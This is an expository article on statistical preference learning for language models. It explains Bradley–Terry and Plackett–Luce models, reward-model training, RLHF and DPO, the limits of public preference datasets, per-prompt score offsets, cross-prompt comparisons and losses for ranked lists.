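# Preference learning when each prompt brings newly generated candidate outputs

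## From ranking fixed items to ranking newly written responses

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people prefer from their past choices and ratings, and predicts their future choices. Much of it developed around fixed collections of items. On a film service, for example, thousands of subscribers rate the same few thousand films, so each new rating adds to the existing data on one film and one subscriber. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also collect preferences, but the responses being compared are new each time. A person types a request (the prompt), the model writes two answers (the responses), and the person picks the better one. Probably nobody will see either response again, and a second person who typed the same prompt would get two different ones.

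Both settings often rely on the same statistical model, so the effect of losing the repetition is easiest to see there.

### Scoring a fixed pool

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names it carries, formalised it in 1952. Every item i in the pool has a score r(i), and the chance that i wins a comparison against j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

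P(i beats j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))] = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores mean even odds. An item that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins about 95% of the time. To rank a pool, an analyst collects wins and losses, finds the scores that make those results most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate), and sorts the items by score.

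*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the chatbot arena as a case where this works as intended. Visitors to an arena submit a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for one. The paper cites data on 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which averages over 26,000 comparisons per model and about 200 for each of the 8,385 possible pairs. The answers are new for each prompt, but the same models keep writing them, and each vote counts towards those models' scores.

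Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* when such scores can be recovered. Adding the same number to every score changes no winning probability, so the scores are unique only up to a constant, which analysts usually fix by making the scores sum to zero. That convention is enough if the comparison graph is connected. In this graph, each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that have been compared. If the points fall into two separate groups, each group has its own arbitrary constant, and the data can't show how one group ranks against the other.

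A finite estimate requires more than a connected graph. Ford proved in 1957 that the maximum likelihood estimate exists and is unique exactly when the record of wins and losses is strongly connected, meaning that however the items are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. If an item is undefeated, for example, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Analysts can prevent this with a penalty on large scores or a prior distribution, but the size of the undefeated item's lead then depends partly on that choice.

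A reliable ranking also requires enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues give a theoretical lower bound on the order of N log N random comparisons for N items, and cite a method that needs N log³ N. Fang and colleagues describe sharper analyses showing that on the order of N log N is enough when pairs are chosen at random. With fewer, some items will probably not have been compared with anything. For 130 models, N log N is several hundred comparisons, and the arena has 1.7 million.

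With hundreds of votes on a pair, an analyst can also test the Bradley–Terry model by comparing the predicted share of wins with the observed one. The model describes the 8,385 pairwise probabilities with only 129 free parameters, and it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

When the items are individual responses, the usual data contain N/2 comparisons for N responses, as Sun and colleagues point out, because each response is compared only once. The comparison graph therefore consists of isolated pairs. In each pair, one response has won its only comparison and the other has lost, so Ford's condition fails within every pair. More data of the same kind do not help, since each new comparison adds two new responses. Developers get around this by computing the score from features of the text, so that every comparison helps fit one shared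 function.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *PerSPL* that when a scoring function is fitted to comparisons within prompts, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The rejected response to the first prompt outscores the preferred response to the second by 99 points, even though both pairs are ordered correctly. This does no harm when choosing among responses to one prompt, but a single threshold for "good enough" across prompts will give wrong results.

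### Fixed labels and new objects

These two situations had names in preference learning well before chatbots. In *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguished label ranking from object ranking. In label ranking, every input shares the same finite set of labels, and the task is to order all of them for each new input. Their example is predicting how a person would rank a fixed set of holiday apartments from the person's demographic details. In object ranking, the items come from a reference set that may be infinite, features usually describe each item, and the task is to learn a function that can order any small subset of them. Their example is a search engine that learns from clicks how to order pages.

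Label rankers tie what they learn to specific labels. One standard technique, which *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) includes in its tests, trains a separate classifier for each pair of labels. With music genres, for example, one classifier predicts whether a person prefers rock to pop, another rock to classical, and a third pop to classical. Another common technique fits a separate list of weights for each label. Neither technique can rank a label that was absent from the training data.

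Generated responses therefore belong with object ranking, although plain object ranking has no context, and a good answer to one prompt may be useless for another. *Dyad Ranking Using a Bilinear Plackett-Luce Model* (Schäfer and Hüllermeier, 2015) added context by ranking dyads, which are pairs of a context and an alternative, with features for both. If a listener ranks rock above classical and classical above jazz, a model with features for the genres can predict that pop belongs near the top, even with no data about pop. A label ranker can't do this because it treats the genres as bare names. Schäfer and Hüllermeier noted that object-ranking methods apply here if the whole dyad is treated as the object, and their *Dyad Ranking Using Plackett-Luce Models Based on Joint Feature Representations* added a version in which a neural network learns the joint features. If the listener is replaced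 by a prompt and the genre by a response, the result is close to what language-model developers now train.

Some tools from label ranking still apply to newly written responses. Thies and colleagues developed measures of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, for rankings of a fixed item set. They applied one of these measures to models that score four candidate responses per prompt, converting the scores into a probability that each candidate is the best. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate on the benchmark, though the correlation was imperfect. The measure can be used here because it needs only probabilities over the four responses and no earlier data on any of them.

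### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually collect comparisons to change how a language model behaves. The common procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups that independently proposed learning from qualitative preferences in 2011.

1. Developers take a set of prompts and sample two or more responses to each. The responses come from the policy, which is the generative model seen as a probability distribution over responses, or from several different models.
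2. Raters read the responses to a prompt side by side and mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y), a function that gives response y to prompt x a numerical score. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, they minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again.
4. They adjust the policy so that its responses score highly, normally with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. A cheaper option is to leave the policy alone, sample several responses and deliver the one with the top score.

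Kaufmann and colleagues see practical advantages in keeping the third and fourth steps separate. Fitting a reward model is ordinary supervised learning, developers can evaluate the model on its own, and it can then score any number of responses that no rater has read.

The third step rests on assumptions about raters that the formula doesn't show but Sun and colleagues spell out. The assumptions are that every response has one true score for its prompt, and that a rater perceives that score plus a personal bias and picks whichever response then comes out higher. The difference between a rater's biases towards the two responses is also assumed to be an independent draw from a logistic distribution. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from these assumptions. (With a Gaussian distribution instead, the result is the older Thurstone model.) The independence assumption looks doubtful for people.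 Someone who always prefers short answers has a bias that is predictable from one prompt to the next, but the formula treats it as independent noise each time.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. The idea starts from the fourth step. Let π₀ be the reference policy, usually the model before preference training, and let β set the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, with distance measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any reward r, the policy that strikes the best balance is

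π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It is one of the per-prompt constants described above, and it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from that of another. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves a loss that contains only the policy and its reference:

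L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ) ],

where E is the average over the recorded comparisons. Minimising it raises the probability of preferred responses, relative to the reference policy, against that of rejected ones. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, describe the log ratio of the two policies as an implicit reward and β as the sensitivity of choices to differences in it. Developers normally fix one β for all comparisons, with 0.1 a common default.

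Kaufmann and colleagues report that optimising a policy directly from feedback was rare for a long time, and that interest returned mainly with the fine-tuning of language models. Direct optimisation shortens the procedure, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as the reward model it replaces, so any gap in the data affects it too.

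### What the data record

Methods that suit a film catalogue or an arena assume that items recur, that each item collects many labels, that the labels show who gave them, and that the items existed before anyone set out to measure preferences. Preference datasets for language models depart from these assumptions to different degrees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets. Anthropic HH contains judgments of how helpful and harmless a model's responses are. PRISM was designed to capture differences in values and includes demographic details of its raters. Zhang and colleagues built the third, Community Alignment, with raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A rater ID in the table is a non-identifying code that links all the labels from one person.

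| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Rater IDs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The figures in the first row are not strictly comparable. Raters for Community Alignment chose one response out of four, over two to four turns of a conversation. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues evidently count each choice among four as one comparison. In Anthropic HH, a comparison is a choice between two responses.

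In the first two datasets, only one person judged the responses to each prompt. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, relies on overlapping ratings. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe its input as an incomplete set of product ratings by a set of users, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. The technique fills the gaps by finding users who agree on the products they have both rated. With generated responses, nearly every column holds a single entry, so there are no overlapping ratings to compare. If a rater rejects a response, we cannot tell whether the response was poor or the rater's taste was unusual. We also cannot tell from one label whether 55% or 95% of people share a preference.

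The Community Alignment dataset partly addresses this problem. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same responses, which directly shows how much they disagree. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset with such overlap, apart from an earlier one limited to safety. The overlap still covers only existing responses, not the new ones a chatbot will write when its next user asks something else.

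The lack of rater IDs in Anthropic HH is a different kind of loss, because the information once existed. The 115 raters averaged roughly 1,470 labels each, over twenty times the median in Community Alignment. That would be plenty for studying individual taste if we could tell which labels came from the same person. The dataset also has no demographic or subgroup annotations, and Imai and colleagues used it as a comparatively homogeneous control case. Homogeneity may be a fair working assumption for a small pool of raters with a narrow brief, but the missing annotations are not evidence that the raters agreed.

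The fourth assumption, that the items existed beforehand, fails in all three datasets. A language model writes the candidate set, the responses to a prompt that a rater sees together, whereas a film catalogue does not depend on the survey that measures its popularity. Raters can therefore express preferences only between responses the model happened to write, which is why Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to produce deliberately varied candidates for Community Alignment. Fang and colleagues also note that the usual statistical analyses treat the choice of which items to compare as independent of how strong the items are. RLHF deliberately breaks that independence, since its last step trains the policy to write higher-scoring responses. If developers then collect a second round of comparisons, the candidates come from the altered policy, and the first round describes responses that the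 policy is now less likely to write.

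## Scoring responses that are each compared only once

A chatbot arena gives every language model its own Bradley–Terry score, but a developer who tried to do the same for every response would have far too little data. Forty thousand comparisons of newly written responses form 40,000 unconnected pairs, because each response appears in only one comparison. Recovering scores for N responses would take on the order of N log N linked comparisons, or about 900,000 for these 80,000 responses.

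Penalising large scores would make the estimates finite but not useful. Suppose the developer minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) for each pair plus a small multiple of the squared scores. Every preferred response then gets the same positive score s, and every rejected response gets −s, so the scores add no information to the labels. A newly generated response hasn't been compared with anything, so it has no score, even though the purpose of a reward model is to score new responses.

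Sun and colleagues point out that sports analysts have a similar problem with a team that has barely played. The analysts estimate its strength from known characteristics, such as its line-up or funding. Springall brought this idea into the Bradley–Terry model in 1973 by making each score a weighted sum of known characteristics, and reward models apply the same idea to text.

### Bradley–Terry regression

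In Bradley–Terry regression, the score is a function of a feature vector φ(x, y), a list of numbers that describes prompt x and response y. The simplest version multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), with the same weights w for all responses. The chance that y₁ beats y₂ becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( w · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)] ).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on feature differences. The regression has no intercept because swapping the two responses must change the probability from p to 1 − p.

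For example, a model might have a single feature, with weight w, that equals 1 if a response cites a source and 0 if it doesn't. Four comparisons on different prompts each pair a response that cites a source with one that doesn't, and the response with the source wins three of them. The feature difference is 1 in every comparison, so the likelihood of the data is σ(w)³ · [1 − σ(w)]. It peaks where σ(w) = 3/4, so w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For a new pair in which only one response cites a source, the model predicts a 75% chance that this response wins. If both responses cite a source, or neither does, the prediction is 50%. All four labels help to estimate the same weight, even though each of the eight responses appears in only one comparison.

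Four labels are still weak evidence. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses a standard formula for the Fisher information that a comparison contributes. With one weight, each comparison adds d²p(1 − p), where d is the feature difference and p is the predicted probability. The standard error of the weight is roughly one over the square root of the total. In the example, the total is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the standard error is about 1.15, so an approximate 95% interval for the chance of winning runs from 24% to 97%. With 300 wins in 400 comparisons, the weight would still be ln 3, but the interval would run from 71% to 79%. If the citing response had won all four comparisons, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, as it is for an undefeated team. More data can fix that here, because new responses can also contain citations, even though no response is repeated.

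Developers usually take features from a language model rather than choosing them by hand. The model converts text into long lists of numbers, called internal states, and the final state, or an average of several, can serve as the feature vector. Liu and colleagues list vector lengths of 768 for GPT-2 small, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers often replace a pretrained model's output layer with one that produces a single score, then train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features adapt too.

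Sharing weights has two drawbacks. Fang and colleagues describe a broader family of models in which an item's score is the sum of its own term and a contribution from its features. A reward model sets the item's own term to zero, so two responses with the same features get the same score, however different they look to a reader. A weight also absorbs the effect of anything that tends to accompany its feature. If the responses with sources were also the longer ones, the fitted ln 3 reflects a mixture of citation and length. To separate the two effects, the developer needs comparisons in which the longer response isn't always the one with sources.

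### What more data can guarantee

Sun and colleagues proved a convergence result for the case in which a neural network turns the features into a score. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and the differences between its scores approach the true differences. The proof relies on several conditions:

- The developer knows the features in advance, and they contain everything that determines the true score.
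- The true score changes smoothly as the features change.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and comparisons with a near-certain winner are rare.
- The network has a suitable size and mostly zero weights, and training brings it close to the best fit that it could achieve.

"Enough data" is a demanding condition too. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the bound on the prediction error shrinks in proportion to

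n^(−(1 + a)s / [(1 + a)s + d]),

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, s the smoothness of the true score, and a a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when lopsided comparisons are rarer. With s = 2, a = 1 and 4,096 features, the exponent is about −0.001. Halving the bound would then take roughly 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many comparisons. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges eventually, but it can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons produce useful reward models. A better explanation may be that the problem is much easier than the worst case. Shen and colleagues conjecture that language-model features are already close to linear, and a linear score needs far less data.

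Converting probabilities to scores reduces precision further. The error in a score difference includes the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 101 when one response wins 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare responses with fairly similar scores.

The bound also applies only to the average over pairs that arise in the same way as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because it changes the policy that writes the responses. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that state-of-the-art methods struggled in experiments where the test data came from a different distribution. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) divides such generalisation into four scenarios according to the prompts and the responses. A Bradley–Terry loss with an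 extra regularising term beat the baselines in all four. On complex tasks in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, it improved accuracy by more than 5% over the plain loss. The theorem also does not cover disagreement among raters, since it assumes one true score for everybody.

### Learning only the order

The Bradley–Terry loss pushes a model towards accurate probabilities, but some uses only require it to rank responses correctly. A developer who samples 500 responses and delivers the one with the top score will deliver the same one if every score is doubled, cubed or put through any other increasing function. Sun and colleagues call this weaker requirement order consistency, which means that whenever one response has a higher true score than another, the model must also score it higher.

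Nobody observes the true scores, so the practical target is agreement with the raters' labels. Sun and colleagues prove that sufficiently close agreement with the labels implies a mostly correct order. If a model disagrees with a fraction δε of the labels, and the raters are almost always right, then the model orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − δ of the pairs correctly. For any δ and ε, this lower bound exceeds one half only if the disagreement is below about 1.6%. The raters in their experiments mislabeled at least 5% of pairs, and no model can agree that closely with such raters. The proposition therefore supports order consistency as a target when labels are nearly noiseless, but support for using it with ordinary labels has to come from experiments.

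Sun and colleagues' alternative to Bradley–Terry regression is an ordinary classifier. The developer labels the two responses in each comparison as winner and loser, then trains the classifier to predict the label from a single response's features. The score is the log-odds of winning, ln[P(win) / (1 − P(win))]. Bradley–Terry training has to pass both responses through the same network and subtract the results, so they used only neural networks for it. The classifier can be any standard method, including decision trees.

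In the citation example, the classifier ranks the responses correctly but overstates the gap between them. Responses with a source won three times out of four and those without one won once in four, so their log-odds of winning are ln 3 and −ln 3. Putting the gap of 2 ln 3 into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 90% chance that the response with a source wins, but the rate in the data is 75%.

The score a classifier gives a response also depends on the response's opponents. If all responses face opponents from the same distribution, a higher true score always means a higher chance of winning, so the classifier ranks responses in the order of their true scores. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the distribution of opponents differs between prompts, so this argument holds only among responses to the same prompt.

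Some uses also require more than the correct order. In RLHF, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and a nonlinear change to the scores alters the balance among responses. A system that must choose between a safe action and one that is usually better but occasionally disastrous also needs scores that reflect how much better or worse the possible outcomes are.

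Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a single choice reveals only the direction of a preference, so standard training has to infer its strength by generalising from other comparisons. They use indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly a rater answered. Since some raters are faster than others, their method ranks answer times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one rater. In synthetic tests with simulated answer times, it matched the Bradley–Terry baseline with 61% to 83% of the data.

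### The 12,000-run study

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the following:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Models that wrote the responses | Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 |
| Prompts | The harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic HH |
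| Training comparisons | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 |
| Label errors | Six levels, from about 5% to 38% |
| Choice of pairs | Random, similar in quality, or very different in quality |
| Reward models | Bradley–Terry network, classifier network, classifier built from decision trees |
| Random seeds | Five |

Each part of the dataset supplied more than 40,000 training prompts and about 2,300 test prompts. The language models wrote ten responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt, and Gemma 2B turned all of them into feature vectors. The networks that mapped features to scores had only three layers, so each run took less than half an hour on one processor core, and the researchers could do many runs.

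An existing open-source reward model, which the researchers call the golden reward model, labelled the responses in place of people. For each pair, the simulated rater chose the response with the higher golden score with probability σ(k × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two golden scores and k is the rater's skill. Labels are random when k is 0 and almost perfect when k is very high. To test a trained reward model, the researchers used it to pick one of the 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much higher the golden score was than the base model's.

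With 40,000 comparisons and a skill of 1, the classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry network. They also did better at all four training set sizes. As label errors became more common, the classifiers' performance fell less, but the Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A developer with careful raters therefore has little reason, based on this evidence, to switch from the Bradley–Terry network to classifiers.

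The cause of the classifiers' advantage is unclear. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, apart from the scale factor k, so the Bradley–Terry network used the correct model of their behaviour, yet it performed worse than the classifiers in most settings. The explanation must lie in how the two methods handle noise and limited data, or in the training settings, which the researchers kept at a single default for each type of model. Real raters have individual tastes and sometimes inconsistent preferences, which the simulation omits and which might change the result in either direction. The study also trained small networks on fixed features, whereas developers often train the entire language model. It measured success by picking the best of 500 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores.

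### The offset that same-prompt comparisons leave open

Both methods normally learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant c(x) to all the scores for prompt x doesn't change the predictions for these comparisons, so no number of them can determine c(x). In a linear model, for example, a feature of the prompt alone, such as its length or topic, has the same value for both responses and cancels in the score difference, so the comparisons can't determine its weight.

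To detect such offsets, Xu and colleagues independently draw a preferred response from one comparison and a rejected response from another, then check how often the preferred one scores higher. In their example, the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The preferred response scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (75%), failing only when the preferred 1 is paired with the rejected 100. Within-prompt accuracy is 100%, so a developer who reports only that measure will not notice the problem.

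The offset does not affect the choice among responses to one prompt. It also does not change the ideal policy in RLHF, because the normalising term Z(x) removes it. Two language models that answer the same set of prompts can still be compared by their average scores, since both averages contain the same offsets.

The offset matters when a score is used on its own. With a cut-off of 50, a company would accept both responses to the first prompt in the example and discard both responses to the second. The offset would also mislead a developer looking for the prompts that a model answers worst. Labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up, are also a problem because there is no second response to cancel the offset. Xu and colleagues train their model to keep the average score of each pair near zero so that they can label single responses automatically.

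The classifier avoids the arbitrary constant because its loss depends on the score of one response at a time. Every comparison produces one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning is one half for every prompt, and the scores for each prompt end up centred near zero. A high score therefore means that a response is better than the usual response to that prompt. A mediocre response gets a high score if the others were poor, so the scores don't suit a company that wants a fixed standard of quality.

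### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters could supply the missing information by choosing the better of two prompt–response pairs with different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but the offsets c(x₁) and c(x₂) can differ, so they no longer cancel. In the example, the model gives the preferred response, which scores 1, a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of beating the rejected response, which scores 100. If a rater chose the response scoring 1, the loss would be very large, and training would pull the two offsets together. Once comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains arbitrary.

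Sun and colleagues also argue for cross-prompt comparison, but on the grounds that raters label such pairs correctly more often. Their theorem assumes that raters make fewer mistakes as the gap between two true scores grows, with diminishing returns. It also assumes that the scores of randomly sampled responses to a prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that this distribution has the same shape for every prompt, though its centre and spread may differ. Under these assumptions, cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels. The scores of two responses to the same prompt differ only because of the spread, while those of responses to different prompts can also differ because the centres do. Unequal spreads do not undo this gain, because diminishing returns mean that medium gaps produce more correct labels than an equal mixture of large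 and small ones.

They illustrate label quality with Gaussian scores and a rater who is right with probability σ(k × gap). They report 67.5% correct labels when k² times the variance of the scores for a prompt is 1, and 77.8% when it is 4. These figures seem to contain an error, because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score. With this doubling, their formula gives about 72.5% and 82.8%. The printed percentages are correct if 1 and 4 refer to k² times the variance of the difference. On either reading, a more skilled rater and a wider range of quality improve the labels in the same way.

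The corrected numbers also show how much cross-prompt comparisons could help. Suppose the rater's skill and the variance of scores within each prompt are both 1, so that 72.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the average score also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, the variance of the difference between two scores rises from 2 for same-prompt pairs to 4 for cross-prompt pairs, and the share of correct labels rises to 77.8%.

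A label that is more likely to be correct is not always more informative. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The Fisher information, d²p(1 − p), rises with the feature difference d and falls as the result becomes more predictable. In a model with one feature, it peaks when the favourite wins about 92% of the time, so widening a small gap helps, but a very large gap yields little information. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier advice to compare responses with fairly similar scores.

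The measured gains were largest where same-prompt gaps were small. With 40,000 comparisons and a skill of 1, Sun and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models on both sets of prompts, for all six language models and all three kinds of reward model. The test was still to pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, so the improvement went beyond fixing offsets. They then controlled how much the paired responses differed:

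- For similar pairs, they took the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons improved the results substantially.
- For diverse pairs, they took the best and the worst of the ten. Cross-prompt comparisons then added little, but they did no evident harm.

A developer would already need a reward model to build these pairs. However, the average gap in randomly chosen pairs was close to that in the similar pairs, so ordinary data collection probably lacks contrast too. In follow-up work, Shen and colleagues tested eight methods for choosing which pairs to label, and cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases. The gain was largest for the method that picks the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict with the current model. That fits the formula for information, because responses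 to different prompts can have very different features even when their scores are close.

All of these labels came from golden reward models, which is a particular weakness when comparing responses to different prompts. Developers usually train reward models on same-prompt comparisons. If they trained the golden models this way, each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary offset, and these offsets affected which response the simulated raters chose. A new reward model can learn to reproduce those choices because they are consistent, but people might not choose as consistently between responses to different prompts.

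Raters may find it unclear how to compare responses to different prompts. If one response is a good pasta recipe and the other a good explanation of a tax rule, a rater could judge which serves its own prompt better, which is more useful in general, or which contains fewer mistakes. Raters who interpret the task differently can disagree even if they have the same opinion of both responses. Harm is probably easier to compare, since people can often say which of two unrelated responses is more dangerous.

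The theorem leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that a gap of a given size is equally easy to see within a prompt and across prompts. In the example with 72.5% and 77.8%, the whole advantage disappears if the rater's skill is about 30% lower for cross-prompt pairs. Comparing only related prompts might limit the loss. Sun and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues that contrasts responses to identical and similar prompts, but Yin and colleagues did not study how best to spend a labelling budget. Sun, Shen and Ton gave their simulated raters the same skill for both kinds of pair, so their experiments do not show how far skill falls across prompts.

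## Ranking three or more responses at a time

Raters can also give more information by ranking three or more responses to the same prompt. A rater who has compared two responses has to read only one more to rank three, and that ranking gives three pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula covers only two responses, so developers need a model of the whole ranking.

### The Plackett–Luce model

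The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its score. If y₁ is the best response to prompt x and y_K the worst, the probability of the ranking is the product, for i = 1 to K, of

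exp(r(x, y_i)) / [exp(r(x, y_i)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))].

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the rater picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. The rater then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. That leaves C in last place, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

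A developer might instead multiply the Bradley–Terry probabilities that A beats B (0.731), B beats C (0.731) and A beats C (0.881), which gives 0.471. This treats the three comparisons as independent, so they can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. No ranking corresponds to a cycle, but with these scores cycles occur 12.7% of the time. Excluding them and rescaling gives 0.539, which doesn't match Plackett–Luce either.

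Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry give the same probability for any single pair. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that the probabilities of all Plackett–Luce rankings with A above B add up to the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. The models differ in how the pairs depend on one another. If three responses have equal scores, A ranks first in a third of Plackett–Luce rankings but would win two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons a quarter of the time.

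### What raters record

Raters can stop short of a full ranking. The table shows what four formats yield for five responses.

| Format | What the rater records | Judgments needed | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | The order of all five | 7 | 10 |
| Top two | The best and the second best | 6 | 7 |
| Best and worst | The two extremes | 6 | 7 |
| Best of five | The favourite | 4 | 4 |

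The third column gives the number of two-way judgments that a perfectly consistent rater may need with the most efficient procedure. The rater reads five responses in every format, so by this count a full ranking yields a lot of information for the effort. But real raters find some judgments much harder than others. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, note that people may struggle to rank several candidates when the differences are subtle. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, suspect that the order of the lower places adds noise. Neither group tested its claim on human raters.

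A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36, but these pairs are not independent. They all come from one person on one occasion, and each response appears in eight of them, so misreading one response can corrupt eight pairs. Five responses yield ten pairs but can be ranked in only 120 ways, whereas ten independent comparisons have 1,024 possible outcomes. If Plackett–Luce holds, a Bradley–Terry fit to all the pairs still approaches the right scores as the number of rankings grows. However, error bars that count every pair as a separate label will usually be too narrow.

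According to Tang and Feng, many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst. When people supply the rankings, keeping only these two exaggerates the difference between them. In the example, A beats C in 88% of direct comparisons, but A ranks first in 95% of the Plackett–Luce rankings that put A and C at opposite ends. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those pairs would give a gap of 3 instead of 2.

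Other feedback sorts responses into good and bad, with no order inside either group. An exact Plackett–Luce likelihood must then sum over every possible order of the good ones, which means 120 orders for five good responses and more than 3.6 million for ten. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) replaces this likelihood with the probability of drawing each good item exactly once, and no bad one, in random draws with replacement. The substitute is quick to compute and never exceeds the exact value, but it can be far too low. In one example where A and B are good and C is bad, the exact probability is 0.70 and the substitute is 0.33. The method beat other versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on recommendation benchmarks, where the items come from a catalogue.

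### Losses for ranked lists

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, set an early pattern for training on rankings. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers converted each ranking into all its pairs. They trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs from each prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass because the pairs from one ranking are closely related. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch prevented this and improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation, since the network had to process each response only once.

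LiPO (2024) also breaks a list into pairs but gives the pairs different weights. Each response in the list has a quality label. A pair's weight grows with the difference in quality and with how much swapping the two responses would change the top of the ranking, so a mistake about first place is penalized more than one about seventh. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites LiPO among the methods that learned more from lists than from isolated pairs.

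Listwise DPO keeps the ranking whole. It takes the Plackett–Luce formula and replaces each score with DPO's implicit reward, g(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. The loss for a ranking is the sum, for i = 1 to K − 1, of

−log( exp(g(y_i)) / [exp(g(y_i)) + … + exp(g(y_K))] ).

As in ordinary DPO, the term β log Z(x) cancels, and with two responses the two losses are identical.

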